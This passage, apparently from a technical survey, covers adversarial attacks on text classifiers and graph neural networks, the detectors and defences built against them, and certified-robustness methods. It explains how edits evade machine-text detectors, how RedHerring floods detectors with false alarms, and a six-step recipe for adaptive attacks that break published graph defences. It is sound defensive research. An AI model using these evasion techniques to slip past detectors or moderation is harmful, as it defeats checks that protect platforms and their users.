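The inner maximum is the attacker's search problem. Because the parameters $\theta$ keep changing, the search has to start again for every example in every epoch. A few gradient steps are enough for images, but text requires a search through discrete edits. TextFooler made an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking 25,000 reviews once would mean running the model about 28 million times. Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass per review, which takes about as much computation as three queries. Training against TextFooler would therefore take several hundred times as much computation.

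Lei and colleagues attacked the finished model once, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained, which takes less computation. Retraining only partly protected their classifiers, and an attacker can search for new edits against the retrained model.

### When the defender has the attack code

Training on edits should work best when the defender knows exactly which edits to expect. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to detect machine-written text under these conditions. The organisers took text from 11 language models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and altered it with 11 types of edit. Nine teams entered detectors, and they had the code that produced the edits. The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught.

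| Edit | Average of all detectors | Leidos | Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 69% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| Misspellings | 66.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Invisible spaces | 67.9% | 84.2% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Look-alike characters | 49.2% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| Synonyms | 61.3% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 43.5% |
| Paraphrases | 60.6% | 96.3% | 91.6% | 80.3% |

Leidos and Pangram were the strongest teams (the Leidos column shows one of its four detectors). Binoculars was an existing detector that the organisers included for comparison. Pangram normalised every text first, which helps explain why invisible spaces had no effect on it. Normalisation cannot undo a synonym or a paraphrase, and Dugan and colleagues conclude that both remain difficult even when defenders have the attack code. That is true of the average detector, but the best ones still caught 96% to 99%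 of these texts. Synonyms were particularly effective against Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models.

Even the best results come from a mild test, because the edits were fixed in advance, not chosen to fool a particular detector. The data also contained accidental clues. For example, only the machine-written recipes had numbered steps. When the organisers removed the most obvious clues, the score of one model they trained fell from 92.7% to 89.7%.

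### Spotting replaced words

A detector can protect a classifier without retraining it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose training consisted of spotting words that another model had replaced. Word-substitution attacks also replace words, and the replacements often fit their context poorly. RTD-Guard has four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
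2. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the text before and after hiding them, and records the confidence in the class $c$ that the classifier first predicted.
4. It flags the text if the squared change in confidence, $(f(x)_c - f(x_{\text{hidden}})_c)^2$, is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of more than 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from "Sci/Tech" to "World" with a confidence of 0.54. Hiding the suspicious tokens returned the label to "Sci/Tech" with a confidence of 0.96. Confidence in "World" therefore fell to at most 0.04, so the squared change was at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

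The table shows the share of attacks on BERT that each detector caught on AG's News when it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. WDR deletes each word in turn and feeds the resulting changes in the classifier's output to a trained model. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. The perplexity detector flags text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. The stricter TextFooler is the version by Morris and colleagues.

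| Detector | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 64.1% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 31.4% | 66.2% | 23.0% |

RTD-Guard needs only two queries per text, while WDR needs more as the text gets longer. On 2,444 news texts, RTD-Guard took 35 seconds and WDR took 384. Zhu and colleagues also compared RTD-Guard with a detector that hides the words with the largest gradients. Hiding more words made that detector worse, because in an ordinary review the words with large gradients often carry the opinion. The words that ELECTRA flags as odd in ordinary text are more often names and rare terms, which matter less to the label.

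A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 texts are attacks, a detector that catches nearly all of them would also flag 99 of the 990 ordinary texts.

The tests used existing attacks that were not adapted to RTD-Guard. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it too and reject any replacement it marks as suspicious. The attacker could also spread the attack's effect over more than five words, so that hiding five would change the classifier's confidence less. Such an attack would have fewer edits to choose from and might succeed less often, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure this.

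### Raising false alarms on purpose

An attacker can also make a detector useless without fooling the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a classifier screens posts and a detector sends suspicious ones to a human moderator. The attacker alters posts so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still gives the right label. If this happens often, moderators waste time and may start to ignore the detector.

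RedHerring ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the classifier. It then inserts a word suggested by BERT next to the most important word, choosing one that triggers the detector but leaves the classifier's label correct. If no suggestion does both, it keeps the one that moves the detector's score most and goes on to the next word in the ranking. The attacker needs to see the confidence scores of both models.

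Rusert tested RedHerring on three detectors, WDR, FGWS and UAPAD. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and reports an attack if the label changes. Averaged over four datasets and several classifiers, the share of texts that the detectors correctly passed as normal fell by 39 percentage points for WDR and UAPAD and by 62 for FGWS. Short texts were easier to attack. Classifier accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points because RedHerring rejects edits that cause errors but keeps those that happen to correct them.

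Three people then saw each text with the outputs of both models and judged whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 41% of texts altered by RedHerring. The detector's alarm on the RedHerring texts was arguably correct, since the texts had been altered, but it was useless to the moderator because the classifier had made no mistake.

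Training WDR on RedHerring's texts barely helped. On short film reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.0% to 16.4%. A confidence check worked better. It ignores the detector's alarms when the classifier is more than about 90% confident, since ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier unsure. On AG's News, the check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS attacks FGWS caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker who knows about the check can also keep searching until the classifier is confident in the wrong label, as HotFlip did with character edits.

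### Filtering links and neighbours

Many graph defences exploit the tendency of attacks to link unlike nodes. Before training, **Jaccard-GCN** scores each link by dividing the number of features the two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has. It then deletes links that score at or below a threshold. For example, if one paper contains four listed words, another contains three, and they share two, the link between them scores 2/5 = 0.4.

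**GNNGuard** makes a similar comparison inside the model. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes, drops links that score below 0.1 and gives more weight to neighbours that are more similar.

**SVD-GCN** uses only the links. It breaks the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns with a singular value decomposition (SVD), then keeps only the strongest. Nettack's edits mostly affected the weaker patterns, so discarding these should remove the attack. **ProGNN** learns a new weight for every link while training the GNN. Penalties keep the new graph close to the original and favour few links, simple patterns and links between nodes with similar features.

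**Soft-Median-GDC** replaces the average with a smooth version of the median that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. In the earlier fraud example, the fraudster and two accomplices each score +1 and two strangers each score −2. The average is −0.2, so the fraudster looks honest, but the median is still +1. A third stranger would lower the median to −0.5, so a median also fails once there are enough false links.

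### Attacking seven defences

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Researchers had usually computed false links on an undefended GCN and transferred them to the defended model. Before running any experiments, the team chose seven defences to cover the main types, mostly by citation count. These were the five above plus RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain values less weight, and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the graph and penalises predictions that differ between copies.

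They recommend six steps for building an adaptive attack:

1. Work out how the defence operates, for example whether it filters links, adds a term to the training loss or changes the model.
2. Try simple attacks first, such as transferring links from a related model or testing every possible link for one target.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defended model, starting with a fast one. For poisoning, compute the gradient through training.
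4. Replace or remove any part of the defence that blocks the gradient or makes it unstable. Restore the full defence for the final test.
5. Choose a loss that rises when the attack really gets closer to an error, such as the tanh margin loss.
6. Tune the attack's settings, including the number of steps and the step size.

For poisoning, the team developed Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's gradient through training with the relaxed links of Xu and colleagues. Let $p$ be the probabilities of flipping each link and $A_p$ the blended graph they produce. Each round trains a model on $A_p$, giving parameters $\theta_T(A_p)$, and then updates

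$$p \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\left(p + \alpha \nabla_p L_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta_T(A_p), A_p\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi_\Delta$ brings the expected number of flips back within the budget. Metattack commits to one link at a time, whereas Meta-PGD can reverse an early choice. It was usually slightly stronger, but it sometimes stalled when it started from the unaltered graph. Starting from false links found for another model solved this.

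The attack on ProGNN needed several such adjustments. False links computed on one trained copy worked only if the model's owner trained with the same random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues computed them on several copies with different seeds. They also dropped ProGNN's penalty on complex patterns while computing the attack, because the penalty was slow to compute and blocked the gradient.

### How the low-rank filter failed

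SVD-GCN shows why step 4 matters. Nettack does poorly against this defence because it uses its budget on links that the filter then removes. A gradient attack instead has an unstable gradient, because small changes to the graph can greatly change the decomposition.

The team replaced the filter $F$ with a simpler function during the attack. If $\delta$ contains the attacker's changes to the adjacency matrix $A$, they used

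$$F(A + \delta) \approx F(A) + W \circ \delta, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ii} + P_{jj}\right)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The number $P_{ii}$, computed once from the strongest patterns in the original graph, is the share of a change at node $i$ that the filter preserves. If two nodes have values of 0.9 and 0.7, a new link between them gets a weight of 0.8, so most of it survives. If the values are 0.05 and 0.03, the weight is 0.04 and the link almost disappears. The gradient for each link is multiplied by its weight, which steers the attack towards links that the filter will keep.

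These were mainly links between nodes that already had many, because such nodes dominate the strongest patterns. On the real SVD-GCN, the attacks changed at most 5% of the links and lowered accuracy on Cora ML to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, apparently poisoning and evasion of the whole graph. Random guessing among the seven classes would be right 14% of the time. An earlier adaptive attack by SVD-GCN's designers did much less damage, even though it could make fractional changes to links throughout the graph.

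Building a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. The attack on Jaccard-GCN only had to avoid links that the filter would delete. Two papers from different fields can easily share a word, and the successful false links joined different classes about as often as those used against an ordinary GCN.

### What the defences kept

The adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks. For attacks on the whole graph, robustness here means the model's lead in accuracy over a network that ignores links, summed over all attack budgets up to the one where the lead disappears. A 40% drop in robustness is therefore not necessarily a 40% drop in accuracy.

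Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC still helped in some settings, but less than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML, so a defence that works on one graph may not work on another.

The team tuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness, so poor settings did not bias the comparison against the defences. The comparison may even have favoured them, since researchers had spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while the attacks on the defences were new. Stronger attacks could therefore reveal further weaknesses in the defences.

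Different defences failed against different edits. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, and the false links that got past GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features. When the team tried each whole-graph attack on the other models too, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases. The team published the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a defence works, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the attacks designed for it.

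### Adversarial training for graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to compute gradients through all the attacks made during training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier tests of adversarial training against evasion were flawed because the training graph already contained the test nodes and their original links. A model could be perfectly robust by storing that graph and ignoring any altered version it received later, without learning anything useful about new nodes.

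Earlier methods also used self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those labels. The first model uses the unaltered graph, so its labels contain information about the test nodes from before the attack. Gosch and colleagues found that, on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the robustness that Xu and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Without self-training, adversarial training could even make a GCN less robust.

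They made three changes. First, they removed the test nodes from the training graph, so a model could no longer succeed by memorising them. Second, they used models such as GPRGNN, which learns how much to rely on neighbours at each distance:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

Here $H$ holds class scores computed from each node's own features, $\hat{A}^k$ averages them over neighbours $k$ times, and the model learns the weights $\gamma_k$. In the fraud example with two strangers, the fraudster's own score is +1 and the average is −0.2. With $\gamma_0 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.4$, the combined score is $0.6 - 0.08 = 0.52$, so the detector still flags the fraudster. But the same weights would miss a fraudster whose own score is −0.5 and whose two accomplices raise the average to 0.5, since the combined score is $-0.3 + 0.2 = -0.1$. Adversarial training lets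 the model learn weights that balance the two cases, whereas a GCN's averaging rule is fixed.

Third, they limited the number of changes around each node and across the whole graph. By their count, a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average paper has fewer than six links. Without a limit per node, an attack could replace a paper's entire neighbourhood, and training against such attacks teaches the model to ignore useful links. Their attack, LR-BCD, enforces both limits while targeting many nodes at once.

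With these changes, an attack on Cora-ML lowered accuracy only about a quarter as much as it did after standard training. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can match the best existing graph defences.

### Two newer graph defences

Researchers still use transferred attacks to test defences, as two recent examples show. In *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, Wang (2025) trains a GNN, links nodes that have similar internal representations, and compares the new graph with the original. The method scores each original link by how unstable it appears and deletes the 20% with the highest scores.

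Wang tested a GCN on Citeseer by adding false links between test papers and similar-looking papers of other classes. The table shows the GCN's accuracy at each ratio of false links to original links.

| False links | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 15% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

In Wang's experiment, pruning the graph lowered accuracy by as much as the strongest attack did, so the defended model was less accurate than the undefended one at the first two budgets and only 0.1 points better at the third. Wang still presents the pruned graph's stable accuracy as a gain in robustness. The attack was not adaptive, because Wang computed the false links on the undefended GCN. Wang also added them after pruning, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find and delete false links. The attack was also weak.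 Adding 678 false links lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy by 2.2 points, whereas PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 18 points by changing 10% of the links.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose GJDNet, a model that projects each node's features into three separate spaces and measures how similar linked nodes are in each. Within each space, it excludes neighbours whose similarity is far from what is typical for that node, so a false neighbour that looks unusual in one space need not affect the others. Training pulls nodes of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. GJDNet can leave a node unclassified if it lies too far from every class.

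Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against Min-Max, which attacks the whole graph, and against Nettack and random edits. Under Min-Max, GJDNet was the most accurate of ten models on Cora, Citeseer, a graph of Amazon products and four graphs with low homophily. On Pubmed, SimPGCN was more accurate when the attack changed at least 10% of the links. The researchers describe the attacks without mentioning any adaptation to GJDNet. An adaptive attacker could look for nodes of another class that are about as similar to the target as its existing neighbours are, since GJDNet's filter would let links to them through.

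## Proving that no allowed edit can succeed

A certificate proves that no edit in the perturbation set changes a model's prediction for a particular input. It therefore rules out even stronger attacks that stay within that set, which testing against known attacks cannot do. It covers no other edits, so a certificate against synonym substitutions does not cover typos, and a certificate for two deleted links does not cover the deletion of three. Because a certified prediction may still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no allowed edit changes the prediction.

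### Covering every synonym at once

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above 0. A three-word review has scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the lowest-scoring synonyms of these words have scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The lowest possible total is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the review stays positive whichever synonyms the attacker chooses. With eight synonyms per word, there are 729 versions of the review, and calculating the lowest total shows that all of them are labeled positive without checking each one.

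Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, extended this idea to neural networks with interval bound propagation. The method has three steps:

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate among the word and its allowed replacements.
2. Compute the range of every number in the next layer from these ranges, and repeat for each layer.
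3. Certify the text if the correct class wins even at the worst end of the final ranges.

For example, if $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 3, then $2a - b$ lies between $2 - 3 = -1$ and $4 - 0 = 4$. After a ReLU, the range is 0 to 4.

Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight replacements for each word, which gave the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ possible versions. Certifying 1,000 reviews still took only five seconds, while running a genetic attack on them took over three hours.

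### Why the ranges become too wide

The ranges can include inputs that no text produces. If two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the ranges also include (1, 1).

Later layers can make the computed ranges even wider than the true ones, because interval arithmetic treats each number as if it varied independently. If one layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer does the same to those results, the outputs are $2a$ and $2b$. When $a$ and $b$ each have a range of width 1, the true output ranges have width 2. But interval arithmetic gives width 2 after the first layer and 4 after the second, since it doesn't account for $a+b$ and $a-b$ depending on the same two numbers. After ten such layers, the computed ranges are 32 times too wide.

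*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result for this reason.

Training can keep the ranges narrow in smaller networks. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}}$$

They widened the ranges gradually during training and added a layer that rearranges the word embeddings so that synonyms fit into a tighter box. Without that layer, they certified at most 52.2% of reviews. An epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, far less than adversarial training with a search attack would need.

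### What the gap between attack and proof means

A model's worst-case accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy may be too low because interval bounds can be too wide to certify a safe text. The table shows both measures for 1,000 IMDB reviews. "Altered copies" refers to the four randomly altered versions of each review that Jia and colleagues added to the training data.

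| Model and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, altered copies | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Even a perfect attack with the same synonyms could lower the accuracy of the CNN trained with interval bounds by at most 0.8 points more. For the CNN trained on altered copies, the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Either the attack missed many harmful edits or the bounds are too wide, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

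The guarantee came at a price, since the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

### Growth bounds and their reported accuracies

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how fast a model's outputs can change. Their growth bound matrix $M$ contains, for every output $i$ and input number $j$, an upper limit on the rate at which one changes with the other anywhere in the input range. If a substitution changes the input numbers by $\delta$, then

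$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

If the limits are 0.5 and 2 and the changes are 0.4 and 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Training penalises the sum of all the entries of $M$. For a bidirectional LSTM, an epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. With $T$ as the limit on curvature, they give the bound

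$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

This guarantee is never tighter than the first one, although they present it as tighter. The sum with $M$ already limits the change by itself, and the second term only adds to that limit. A curvature limit would help if the first term used the gradient at the actual input, which may be much smaller than $M$. Penalising curvature may still make a model harder to attack in practice.

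The two papers report "certified" accuracies of 84.3% on IMDB and 90.7% on Yahoo, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, but their results tables list these figures as accuracies under the particle swarm attack. Neither paper defines any measure other than accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under attack, so neither figure is a proven lower limit.

The 90.7% figure also covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model was right on 63.3% of unaltered texts, so it would get about 57% of all texts right under attack. The 2025 method reached 67.3% on the same task, apparently measured over all sampled texts, so the newer method may be less accurate under attack than the 2025 one.

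### Voting over random synonyms

Interval and growth bounds require a separate calculation for each type of network. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's predicted labels, so it works with BERT. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to that label, not to the model's prediction on a single text.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates the copies by replacing every word with a random member of its replacement set, which contains up to 100 similar words. Synonyms have overlapping sets, so if "good" and "decent" each have 100 words in their sets and share 98, an attacker who swaps one for the other changes at most 2% of the random draws at that position.

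For a whole text, let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and the set of any of its allowed synonyms. If the attacker can replace every word, the vote share of any class changes by at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The winning class may lose up to $q_X$ of the vote while the runner-up gains as much, so the certificate requires a lead of more than $2q_X$. If ten words each have an overlap of 98% and the others have no synonyms, then $q_X = 1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$, and the winner needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. With 35 such words, the required lead exceeds 100 points, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

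The method still works on long reviews because many words have no synonyms or belong to small groups. Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

As with normalisation, treating all connected words alike would discard too much information. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by their synonym lists, 19,122 of 50,000 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only the most similar words from each chain. The table shows how the maximum size of the set affected a CNN's results on IMDB.

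| Maximum set size | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more but also put more unrelated words into the copies. With sets of up to 100 words, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.4%. Ye and colleagues estimate the vote from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. They can set this chance to, for example, 1%.

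Certified accuracies depend on the synonym table as much as attack success rates do. Interval bounds certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in the original study but 79.7% when Ye and colleagues ran the method with their own table.

An attacker can also use substitutions that are not in the table. Bouri and Saoud report that BERT with SAFER had an accuracy of only 9.5% on IMDB under TextFooler. TextFooler ran with its default candidates, many of which may be missing from the table, so this result does not contradict the certificates.

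### Hiding random words

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, needs no synonym table. It makes several copies of the text, hides random words in each, classifies what remains and takes a vote over the results. A changed word can affect a copy's classification only if it stays visible in that copy.

Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

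$$1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If each copy shows 10 of a text's 100 words and two words are changed, 19% of the copies show at least one changed word. The votes on all other copies stay the same, so a lead of more than 38 percentage points guarantees the result. With six changes the lead must exceed 95 points, and with seven no lead is large enough.

SAFER restricts which words the attacker may use, while RanMASK restricts how many they may change. In Jin and colleagues' IMDB tests, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or 13 in an average review, which is more than a certificate like RanMASK's could usually cover. Bouri and Saoud list RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler as 22.0%.

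Another drawback of allowing any replacement is that the certificate covers changing "good" to "bad", which can reverse the right answer in a short review. A certified prediction may then be over-robust, meaning that it stays the same when the right answer changes, as some GNN predictions do.

### Certificates against typos

Interval bounds need a fixed number of positions, so they cannot handle inserted or deleted characters, which shift every later character. Replacements are also difficult, because if the attacker may replace any one character with any other, the range at every position must include the whole alphabet. Together the ranges then cover every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all those texts the same label.

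Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, solved this for convolutional networks. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Their method, LipsLev, finds a number $G$ such that each edit changes the difference between two class scores by at most $G$. If the correct class $y$ leads another class $c$ by $f_y - f_c$, that lead can withstand

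$$\left\lfloor \frac{f_y - f_c}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If $G$ is 1 and the lead is 2.5, any two edits leave a lead of at least 0.5.

LipsLev computes $G$ by multiplying one factor per layer. The first is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings. For an insertion or deletion, this is the length of the longest embedding, and for a replacement, it is the greatest distance between any two embeddings. In a convolutional layer with windows of three characters, a changed character appears in three windows and is multiplied by a different set of weights in each, so the factor adds up the sizes of all three sets. The last factor measures how differently the output layer weights the two classes.

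Since a product of worst cases can become very large, training keeps $G$ at 1. On AG's News, LipsLev certified 38.8% of articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. Checking an article takes one run of the model, while an earlier method had to test every possible single replacement, which can take tens of thousands of runs. However, Charmer needed 3.7 edits on average to fool BERT on this dataset, so certificates for one or two edits don't cover realistic attacks.

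### Random links

Voting also works for graphs, but the random changes have to suit a graph in which most pairs of nodes have no link. Flipping every pair of nodes with a probability of 1% in each copy of Cora removes about 53 of the 5,278 links and adds about 36,600 false ones, or seven for every genuine link that remains. Yet these copies provide almost no guarantee. A link that the attacker adds appears in 99% of the copies made after the attack but in only 1% of those made before it, so almost every vote could change.

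Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) therefore introduced separate rates for adding and deleting links. To see why this helps, suppose the randomly edited copies of the graph lose each link with a probability of 60% and never gain any. A class wins 90% of the votes, and the attacker adds one false link. The random deletions remove that link from 60% of the new copies, leaving them just like the old ones. The class therefore keeps at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the votes and still wins. With two false links, the guaranteed share falls to 32%, which is too low to guarantee a win.

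Deletions are easier to cover because the random copies already delete most links. If the attacker deletes one genuine link, the new copies look like the 60% of old copies that lacked it. The other 40% can contribute at most 40 percentage points of the class's 90% vote share, so the class won at least 50/60 = 83% of the votes on copies without the link.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, used a single rate and let the attacker change only the target node's links. On 100 test papers from Cora, a GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% against five changed links, 50% against ten and 49% against 15. Without an attack, an ordinary GCN classifies about 81% of Cora papers correctly.

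Their usual setting flips 30% of the target's possible links, which gives a paper with four citations about 800 false ones. By their formula, a certificate for 15 changes requires more than 99.9% of the votes. A prediction this stable can depend very little on the paper's own links. At a flip rate of 50%, the copies contain no information about these links, and the certified accuracy is the same for any number of changes.

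The vote also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues classified 50,000 random copies for these results. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote would leave too much statistical uncertainty to certify 15 changes at their 99.9% confidence level.

### Exact verification of graph networks

Bounds and votes may fail to certify a node that is safe. Exact verification either proves that the node is safe or finds an edit that changes its class.

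The usual approach is constraint solving. A program represents each link the attacker may change as a yes-or-no variable and describes every layer of the neural network with equations and inequalities. A general-purpose solver then looks for a graph within the edit budget for which the predicted class changes. If it proves that none exists, the prediction is certified.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Like Lei and colleagues' proof for text, theirs uses the subset-sum problem. They also built Roblight, which replaces the general solver with a search designed for graph networks. It starts by marking every link that the attacker may change as unknown, then repeats three steps:

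1. Set all unknown links to their original state and run the network. If the class has changed, the search has found an attack.
2. Compute upper and lower bounds on the scores for all possible states of the unknown links. If the original class wins even in the worst case, stop searching this branch.
3. Otherwise, pick one unknown link and split the search into two branches, one with the link changed and one with it unchanged.

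For example, suppose a fraud detector adds an account's own score of −0.5 to its neighbours' scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.3. A positive total means "fraudulent", and the attacker may delete one link. If all three links were missing, the total would be −0.5, so the first bound cannot rule out a successful attack. Roblight then checks two cases for the link to the neighbour with a score of 1. If the attacker deletes it, the budget is used up and the total is 0.2. If the link stays, the total is at least 0.5, even without the other two. The label is "fraudulent" in both cases, so the account cannot escape detection.

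Roblight saves time by recalculating only the nodes that a change can affect and by starting with links close to the target. It also multiplies each neighbour's features by the network's weights before adding the results, which gives tighter bounds. On Cora cases that every version could solve, these and other improvements reduced the average time from 5.1 to 0.002 seconds.

The table compares Roblight with earlier solvers on four-layer networks that add up the neighbours' features. The earlier solver is GNNev for the first two datasets and SCIP-MPNN for the last two. MUTAG and ENZYMES each contain many small graphs of molecules, and the task is to classify each whole graph, so the sizes given for these two are averages.

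| Data | Nodes | Links | Solved by Roblight | Average time | Solved by other solver | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 10,826 of 10,832 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23 s |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 13,228 of 13,248 | 0.13 s | 12,367 | 15 s |
| MUTAG | 18 | 40 | 1,128 of 1,128 | 0.14 s | 478 | 129 s |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 124 | 3,385 of 3,600 | 16 s | 672 | 114 s |

The times include only solved cases, so they understate the difference where the other solver often ran out of time. The time limit was five minutes for nodes and ten for whole graphs.

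Lu and colleagues also computed the exact number of deletions that each prediction could withstand. On Cora, deleting a single link could change the predicted class of 580 papers (21%). For 1,447 papers (53%), no set of deletions could change the prediction. These figures measure how stable the predictions are, not whether they are correct.

The tests on Cora and CiteSeer allowed only deletions, although the most damaging attacks mainly add links. Allowing additions would raise the number of links to consider in Cora from 5,429 to about 7.3 million, because Roblight treats the two directions of a link separately. The tests on small molecules also allowed additions, with budgets of one to five changes. Roblight proved only 58 of the 1,128 MUTAG cases safe and found a successful attack for each of the others.

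Lu and colleagues know of no exact tool that has handled networks with more than four layers and 32 numbers per node in each layer.
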